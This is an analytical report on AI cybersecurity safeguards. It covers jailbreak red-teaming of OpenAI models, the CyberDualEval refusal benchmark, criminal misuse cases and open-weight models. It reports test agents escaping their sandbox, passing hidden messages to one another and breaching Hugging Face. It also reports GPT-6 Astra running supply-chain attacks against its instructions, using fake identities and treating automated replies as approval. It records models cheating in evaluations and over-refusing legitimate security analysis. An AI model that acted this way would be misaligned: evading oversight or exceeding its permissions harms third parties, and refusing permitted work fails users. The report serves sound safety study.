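It is tempting to compare the institute's 10 hours with the campaign's 229 hours per jailbreak and conclude that the institute was over twenty times as efficient. That would be a mistake for several reasons:

- The campaign's total includes the hours of everyone who found nothing, while the 10 hours are those of one expert team that had already worked with recent Codex models and GPT-5.2 Thinking.
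- The campaign required consistent success on all six prompts. The institute's jailbreak could fail many times on each request, and it never worked on about 22% of them.
- The campaign used older models, and OpenAI changed the reasoner's configuration a few times while testing was under way.

One skilled team took little more than a working day to find a reusable weakness in the safeguards. That is little time for a group planning a campaign that will take weeks, the kind of attacker OpenAI is most concerned about in its threat analysis.

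### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks from its own campaign were not serious enough to delay the launch, given their nature and the other safeguards around the model, and said it would fix them. It accepted that people might find more universal jailbreaks after release, but considered the risk sufficiently small because:

- finding one would be difficult;
- anyone who found one would still face monitoring and account enforcement;
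- its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws, and its rapid repair programme would deal with jailbreaks that became public.

The first reason holds for most users, but the institute's evidence suggests that it doesn't hold for specialists. The third covers only jailbreaks that somebody publishes or reports. A criminal who finds a good one will want to keep it secret, and OpenAI can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. That leaves account enforcement as the main defense against the most capable attackers, even though it depends on the monitor.

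OpenAI also listed the risks it thought would remain: false alarms that fill the review queue, decomposition, failed identity checks, banned users who return, grey areas in the policy and undiscovered universal jailbreaks. It added that a few criminals might gain trusted access despite its vetting.

This list is candid, but the published tests covered only part of it. They measured the monitor's precision and how easily red-teamers found jailbreaks. OpenAI published no figures for how often the identity check accepts an impostor, how often banned users return, or how far an attacker can get using only low-risk requests. Its internal report to the Safety Advisory Group contains more detail, which OpenAI withheld partly because attackers could use it.

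### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK institute repeated the exercise with GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, which is important for a coding model because an agent that has stopped refusing can carry out malicious tasks, not just describe them.

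The February jailbreak had worked on 78% of requests. The later test shows that a skilled team could still bypass the safeguards after several more months of work on them. Comparing the two results doesn't prove that the safeguards had become weaker, because the institute may have used different requests or a different number of tries.

OpenAI says it then significantly strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6. It added the classifiers that read a model's activations, and used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve its coverage of them. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding safeguards, the model was barely more resistant to cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.5.

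### GPT-6 Astra without its outer safeguards

Some published figures for GPT-6 Astra describe only the trained model, while others describe the model together with its monitors. The most quotable figure, a 91.5% refusal rate, is for the model alone.

OpenAI had other AI models write adversarial prompts intended to get past the refusals of its GPT models, then measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The first row of the table shows the results for the cybersecurity prompts. The other rows show average scores from a separate evaluation of how well the models follow the cyber safety policy, where 1 means safe and permitted behaviour and 0 means behaviour the policy clearly forbids.

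| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Safety score in conversations from real traffic | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Safety score in invented agent tasks | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Safety score in agent tasks based on real traffic | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

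Astra failed on 8.5% of the jailbreak prompts, against 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error are about three percentage points for Astra and five for Sol, so chance can't explain the difference. But the choice of prompts favoured Astra. OpenAI says low scores for the older models are to be expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts also came from attackers whose output OpenAI had used to train Astra. The other half came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The 8.5% failure rate combines results from both halves.

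Astra was weakest on cybersecurity, where one adversarial prompt in twelve still worked. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreak prompts about biology and violence. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, but learning to tell cyber defence from attack is presumably harder than learning to recognise requests about biological weapons.

In the other evaluation, Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, doing slightly better on agent tasks based on real traffic and slightly worse in conversations. Astra's improvement was therefore mostly in resisting people who tried to trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol already followed the policy well otherwise.

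A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, refused more of the cyber jailbreaks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

OpenAI also ran a test in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. The model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n* of the attacker's attempts. This is the defender's version of pass@200, and it is much stricter than a refusal rate because one mistake in a long series fails the whole test. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from the ones in its training.

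### GPT-6 Astra with its outer safeguards

An ordinary user of Astra also has to get past the activation classifiers and the safety reasoner. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoner performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Any large improvement since GPT-5.5 must therefore have come mainly from the model's training and the other classifiers.

OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together by retrying known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of them, and running automated searches for new ones. It measured success partly with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 component into working attacks. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit on the benchmark.

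This is good evidence that OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. Anthropic's most precise figure for Claude Fable 5 is similar but covers only the one technique Amazon had reported. The classifier Anthropic added after the June suspension blocks over 99% of attempts that use that technique. Neither result measures how hard it would be to find a new weakness.

OpenAI's searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 23 years on a single graphics processor, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The automated attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. An outsider would need more effort to find the same jailbreaks, but might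 try something that OpenAI's attackers didn't.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the product. They had less access than OpenAI's own team but more than customers have, because they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria during the testing period.

Those criteria were stricter than February's, which required only that a jailbreak produce prohibited content in response to six prompts. Under the later criteria, a jailbreak first had to get the model to do things that the policy forbids. OpenAI then checked how much of the model's skill remained, because a jailbreak can make a model comply but perform worse. For cybersecurity, testers tried the jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench and then on the whole benchmark.

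The newer method is better at identifying jailbreaks that would help a serious attacker. But because the method changed, the fall from six complete universal jailbreaks in February to none in September doesn't measure how much the safeguards improved. Some of the six might have failed the September test. ExploitBench also covers only browser flaws, so a jailbreak that helped someone move through a company's network or write malware might do badly on it.

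OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of Astra's type, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. That is a more defensible aim than stopping every attack, but the published results don't measure that effort consistently. OpenAI reported hours of human work for GPT-5.3-Codex and computing time for Astra, and there is no good way to convert one into the other.

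#### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI reported that, across many subjects, Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. An outside test of a version with safeguards gave a less favourable result, though the test was in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

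### CyberDualEval

A developer can do well in a jailbreak test by blocking nearly everything. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark that also penalises refusals of legitimate security work. The researchers are from Columbia University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the company depthfirst.

The benchmark has 430 tasks, each about a flaw in a real program or a hacking exercise. The researchers make three separate requests for each one:

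- *Analysis.* The model receives the program's code and has to find and explain a flaw.
- *Proof of concept.* The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and has to show that the flaw has some observable effect, such as a crash.
- *Exploit.* The model has to use the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as running code on the target or reading private information.

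Saebo and colleagues count every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Requests for a proof of concept are harder to classify because their danger depends on the flaw. The simplest demonstration of some flaws crashes a program, and an expert would still need to do a lot of work to turn it into an attack, while for other flaws the demonstration is already an attack.

Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 according to how little work an attacker would have left to do. A proof of concept at level 1 shows only that the flaw exists. At level 2 it gives an attacker limited control, and at level 3 it provides a powerful technique that still needs adapting. At level 4 it achieves the attacker's goal or needs only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues treat the 157 requests at levels 1 and 2 as safe and the 273 at levels 3 and 4 as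 risky. Nearly half of all the tasks are at level 4, which helps explain why a cautious developer might block proofs of concept altogether.

To check the ratings, the researchers gave two AI models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. At level 4, one model succeeded 26 times out of 27, up from 15 when it started from nothing. The other model's successes rose from 21 to 26. Both also improved at level 3. The ratings therefore partly reflect how much a demonstration helps an attacker, but they are not exact. In about one comparison in six, two experts disagreed about whether a request fell on the safe or risky side of the line.

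#### Results for plain requests

Saebo and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic and three open-weight models. Five of the seven refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including all 157 that the experts had rated as lower risk. The table shows three of those five and a simple rule of answering every analysis request and refusing everything else. Because these models answered only analysis requests, the share of analysis requests they answered can be calculated from the first column.

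| Model or rule | Safe requests answered | Analysis requests answered | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 51% | 100% |

The researchers combine the two kinds of error into one score: the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky requests refused, minus one. A perfect system would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0. Astra scored 0.724, which was closest to the simple rule's 0.733. That rule is based only on the kind of work requested and ignores how dangerous the particular flaw is.

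The result for Astra agrees with OpenAI's own finding that the model rarely completes proof-of-concept tasks with standard access but usually does with Daybreak Blue, so it is roughly what OpenAI intended. A tester without Daybreak Blue can reasonably complain about the 157 lower-risk requests, but the refusals reflect both a policy choice and a failure to distinguish lower-risk requests from higher-risk ones.

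Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests that asked it only to find and explain a flaw, which is basic defensive work. This figure understates how useful the model would be in practice, because the researchers counted a request as refused when Anthropic's system passed it to the less capable Opus 5, which might still have given a good answer. When Opus 5.5 answered a safe request itself, it succeeded in 78% of the cases the researchers could check, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.8.

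The remaining two, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered some risky requests, and neither distinguished them well from safe ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. Terra refused about 4% and 13%, respectively. In the part of the benchmark where the researchers could verify the results, Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% of the risky tasks and Terra 41.4%, while the open-weight models, which hardly ever refused, completed around 60%.

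#### What did the refusing

For the seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, the companies' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the refusals. The model itself declined in only a few dozen of more than 5,600 cases. Saebo and colleagues therefore mostly measured the outer safeguards, whereas OpenAI's figure of 91.5% measures what remains without them. Their results don't show that the models would have complied without the filters, because the filter often acted before the model could respond, and nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate.

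The researchers also tested five models on a sample of 50 tasks, adding each of four short, plausible explanations of the user's purpose in turn. Three of the models barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an explanation and 20.8% with the least favourable one. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered fewer safe ones, so an honest explanation could leave a defender worse off.

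These results apply to people who ask openly. The benchmark doesn't include serious attempts at jailbreaking, which Saebo and colleagues leave to future work, so a model that refused every risky request here could still fail against a determined attacker. They also ran each model only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance, though this matters little for a model that refused all 703 risky requests.

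Opus 4.8 and Terra often worked for a long time before a refusal, using hundreds of thousands of tokens on average, including both the text they read and the text they wrote. In 12 cases, they had left a working proof of concept or exploit in the user's workspace before the refusal.

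## What misuse cases and incidents show

Testers can calculate a failure rate because they know every request they sent, but nobody has such a list for real crime. Developers publish the cases they catch, so their reports omit criminals whose requests were never flagged. They also omit would-be criminals who gave up after a few refusals, although the restrictions are meant to stop such people. A published case can show that a safeguard failed at least once, but not how often safeguards fail. If the number of published cases rises from year to year, criminals may be using the models more, or developers may be getting better at catching them.

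Security companies that investigate from outside mostly see attackers who make mistakes, so their evidence probably leaves out the most careful criminals. CrowdStrike learned which models a hacker had used against South Korean banks because the hacker had left the records in open directories. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the same AI hacking tool, and got into the databases of ten copies because their owners had configured them badly.

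### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group, which wanted intelligence rather than money, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

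The attackers had built a system that divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them, or deciding which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In a campaign that Anthropic had discovered that June, people had directed the attacks throughout.

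The 80–90% figure measures effort, so it understates how much the people mattered. They made nearly every decision about whom to attack and how far to go. But OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a model removes bottlenecks to scale, and an operator who spends ten minutes on a step that takes hours of work can run many attacks at once.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The model used was from 2025, so this weakness may limit its successors less.

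Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to refuse this kind of work. The operators lied about who they were and falsely claimed the work was defensive testing. Their system also used decomposition, giving Claude each task without the wider context so that each one looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut off the attackers' access to the model after its trained refusals had failed, which is roughly what OpenAI later expected account enforcement to do for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the bans couldn't remove the group from the several networks it had already broken into, and Anthropic found evidence that it had handed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic also couldn't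 see activity on other companies' models, so it couldn't tell whether the group carried on with one of those.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and its account is hard to check because it didn't name the victims. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes the security analyst Michal Wozniak, who called the campaign advanced automation rather than genuine intelligence. That distinction makes little difference to the risk, however, because automation is the concern in OpenAI's framework.

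### Attacks on banks and other financial firms

In autumn 2026, hackers took customer data from several of South Korea's largest banks. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* gives early counts of at least 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 99 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The FBI later said the attackers had stolen information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

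CrowdStrike confirmed that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used ARTEX, a free program that automates penetration testing. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the hacker had used ARTEX and Claude.

It is unclear how much Claude helped the hacker who targeted South Korean banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The hacker also used Claude Code, but it can run other companies' models, and at least some of the sessions ran on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and on xAI's Grok 4.6. Finding Claude Code in the hacker's files therefore doesn't establish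 that Anthropic's safeguards failed.

The motive is unclear too. The FBI called the South Korean attacks financially motivated, but the hacker's records contained no specific plan to make money. These reports describe stolen data, and in some cases system outages, but no stolen money.

A larger theft of card details involved older and cheaper models. Aaj Tak's *चीनी हैकर ने AI को बनाया हथियार*, a Hindi summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a Chinese hacker who stole the details of more than 600,000 credit cards in five days using DeepSeek, Kimi (another Chinese model) and an older version of Claude. The operation cost about $8,000, or a little over one cent per card. A criminal would still have to turn the details into money, and banks can cancel the cards.

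#### CyberCartel

Straiker, a security startup, found that CyberCartel, a group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, had used Claude, Grok and Kimi agents against more than 400 financial firms. The agents collected passwords and customer data and apparently got into some bank accounts with little human help.

Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that 400 is the number of firms targeted and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* treats all 400 as victims. Straiker didn't say how many firms were breached or how much money was taken, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*. Straiker did recover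 a copy of a database with 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, which is solid evidence of a crime, but on a much smaller scale than "400 banks" suggests.

CyberCartel presented itself as an authorised testing team, but the models still refused some of its requests. When one model refused, the group tried another, and if that one refused too, it used attack code it had prepared in advance. The refusals deprived the group of some help but did not end the operation. A developer that looked only at its own logs might have counted each refusal as a success.

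Anthropic revoked the credential the attackers had used to reach Claude. Business Today describes it as compromised, which suggests it belonged to someone else. Amazon reported a similar problem in November. Its decoy systems had recorded AI agents looking for keys to commercial AI models, and attackers using stolen keys to pay for further searches. Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved.

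Stolen keys weaken account enforcement because the developer suspends the victim's account while the attacker switches to another key. An identity check doesn't help much either, since the person who passed it is not the person sending the requests. Unusual activity may still reveal the attacker, so the developer has to monitor verified customers as well.

#### How restrictions affect the choice of model

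The FBI's November notice on ARTEX gives some evidence that restrictions influence which models criminals choose. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems the FBI examined, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The FBI attributed their popularity to their capabilities, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

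If attackers choose a model partly because it doesn't refuse them, then refusals by other models have an effect. The notice doesn't show how large that effect is, because DeepSeek's models are also cheap. It also doesn't show that anyone gave up crime because of a refusal, and the attackers whose systems the FBI examined had found a model that would help them.

#### Unauthorised payments in India

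In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of something closer to Altman's example: AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments at Indian financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attacks reached the payment stage, which matters because that stage of the Bangladesh Bank theft required patient observation of one bank's routines. But "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a model that drafts messages to one that runs most of the attack.

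The South Korean and Latin American cases show models helping with intrusions and data theft, and the Indian warning connects AI with unauthorised payments. None of these cases is the automated bank theft that Altman described, because none shows a model carrying out the whole theft, including getting the proceeds to the thief.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, not from customer misuse. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. The agents were meant to have no internet access.

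The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may have been impossible. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and then reasoned that Hugging Face might have what they needed. 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were from the unsolved group.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and combined them with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems. No person had told them to attack the company. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

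Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the improvised message system and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later.

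Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Earlier tests had not shown whether a model could carry out a multi-stage attack outside an artificial network. These agents did so against a real company. They had advantages that a paying customer might not have, including a huge amount of computing time and the discoveries of other agents, but they first had to find a way out of OpenAI's network.

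An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public with safeguards, played a smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's controls stopped it from getting much further. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied private data into a public dataset. The breach therefore shows that a publicly available model could take part in a real intrusion when its safeguards were off, but not that it could have led one.

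#### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says retrospective testing led it to believe that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". The technical report mostly makes a weaker claim, that the safeguards would have flagged or detected the agents' behaviour. That report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together describe four kinds of evidence.

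| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that screen cyber requests and answers | They would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe | Whether they would catch an agent that starts with a harmless task |
| The instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products | Attempts to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments | How many attempts would remain, since this is a relative figure |
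| Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Whether the agents would have found another way after a refusal |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach | Whether staff would have acted on the alert in time |

The classifiers are the best argument for prevention. ExploitGym asks a model to write working exploits, so in an ordinary product the classifiers should have blocked the work before an agent got stuck and looked for a way out. This supports OpenAI's claim, but mostly shows that the classifiers recognise an explicit request for an attack.

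In May, an agent that OpenAI had given a spreadsheet task tried to break through network restrictions to get files it needed but couldn't reach. The task was ordinary office work, so a filter that checked only the request would have been unlikely to catch the attempt. Safeguards would have had to detect the danger from the agent's later commands, which is the purpose of auto-review and reasoning monitors.

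The claim about monitoring is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI assessed the system it was running in late August, after it had studied the incident, rather than the one it had in July. The June alert also shows that an alarm is only useful if someone acts on it. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

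All of these findings come from OpenAI and concern its own products. They still give good reason to think that restrictions matter, because four separate measures interfered with some part of what happened. If OpenAI is right, the same models could refuse the work or break into another company, depending on how OpenAI had set them up. That makes every unrestricted copy dangerous, including copies a developer uses for testing and copies outsiders reach without permission, as a group reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

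Other models have behaved this way too. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least occasionally in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counted as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action a model took to achieve its goal. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

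### Astra without its cyber classifiers

The UK institute (AISI) later tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The tests ran in a simulation, so no real system was at risk. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra had no instructions to carry one out.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs despite instructions not to, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Some of Astra's behaviour was deceptive, such as creating fake identities to mislead software developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra attacked outside targets less freely but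 still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might have prevented some of these attacks by saying no. But people often leave coding agents to work unattended, so there may be nobody to answer.

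OpenAI's test had ranked the two models the other way. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI had based the test on one incident and concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions. Astra's improvement may be real but not carry over to situations that look different, which would explain why it did worse in AISI's simulation.

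AISI warned that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and taken more risks because nothing was real, or behaved better because it suspected a test. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It also noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't describe what customers should expect from Astra, but it does show how much depends on those safeguards.

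Even AISI, a government body that specialises in testing AI, has had trouble containing models without their usual restrictions. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, it turned on internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to learn what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Agents then took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

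#### The hardened network test

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, it had no route that the builders had deliberately left open, and its defences included automated protection on individual computers. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

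Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

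The simulated network was easier to attack than AISI had intended because a configuration mistake gave the models access to internal services from the start. It was also small, had no security team to notice an intruder, and lacked an important Windows protection for login details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

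AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for this test too. A criminal using Astra through an ordinary account would have to get past OpenAI's filters for the many hours an attack takes, and OpenAI could close the account after any flagged request. Someone with an unrestricted copy would have neither problem, and could repeat the attack for a few hundred dollars.

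## Rival models, open weights and the time left for defenders

OpenAI's filters, bans and identity checks apply only to its own service. A criminal who loses an account there can try another company's model or download an open-weight one. CyberCartel, the group that targeted Latin American financial firms, switched to another model when one refused. Honest customers also switch models. The June suspension of Fable 5 gave Chinese developers an opportunity, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026).

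One company's restrictions matter most while attackers can't get similar help elsewhere. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. A company with weak safeguards can still strengthen them and ban the users it catches, but it can't do either for copies of a model that people have downloaded.

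### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see the requests, connect them to an account or ban the sender. If it later discovers a serious weakness in the safeguards, it can't recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent, because people can keep copying and sharing the model.

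A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the parameters can change those refusals without asking permission. They can train the model to be more permissive, as OpenAI did to make GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Anthropic tested how much of the refusal training in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, survives changes to the model's parameters. The original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic altered the parameters, the model refused 6% of harmful requests, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

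Attackers may not need to alter GLM-5.3 to get past its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques worked in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues published this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open weights. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway.

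Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. This would stop a criminal who has only a laptop, but others can rent the model from hosting companies, which could monitor and ban customers much as OpenAI does. However, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser, and no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's.

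### AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months

In July 2026, AISI estimated how long a capability remains available only from closed models. It gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with the closed models that had the most similar results, and compared their release dates. It concluded that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed frontier closed models by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

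Part of the evaluation was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw or analysing a compiled program. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight called for ten or more years in the field, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. AISI reported detailed results for one network, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thought a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps the model completed.

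| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

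The headline range overstates how capable DeepSeek V4-Pro is. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier for cyber tasks.

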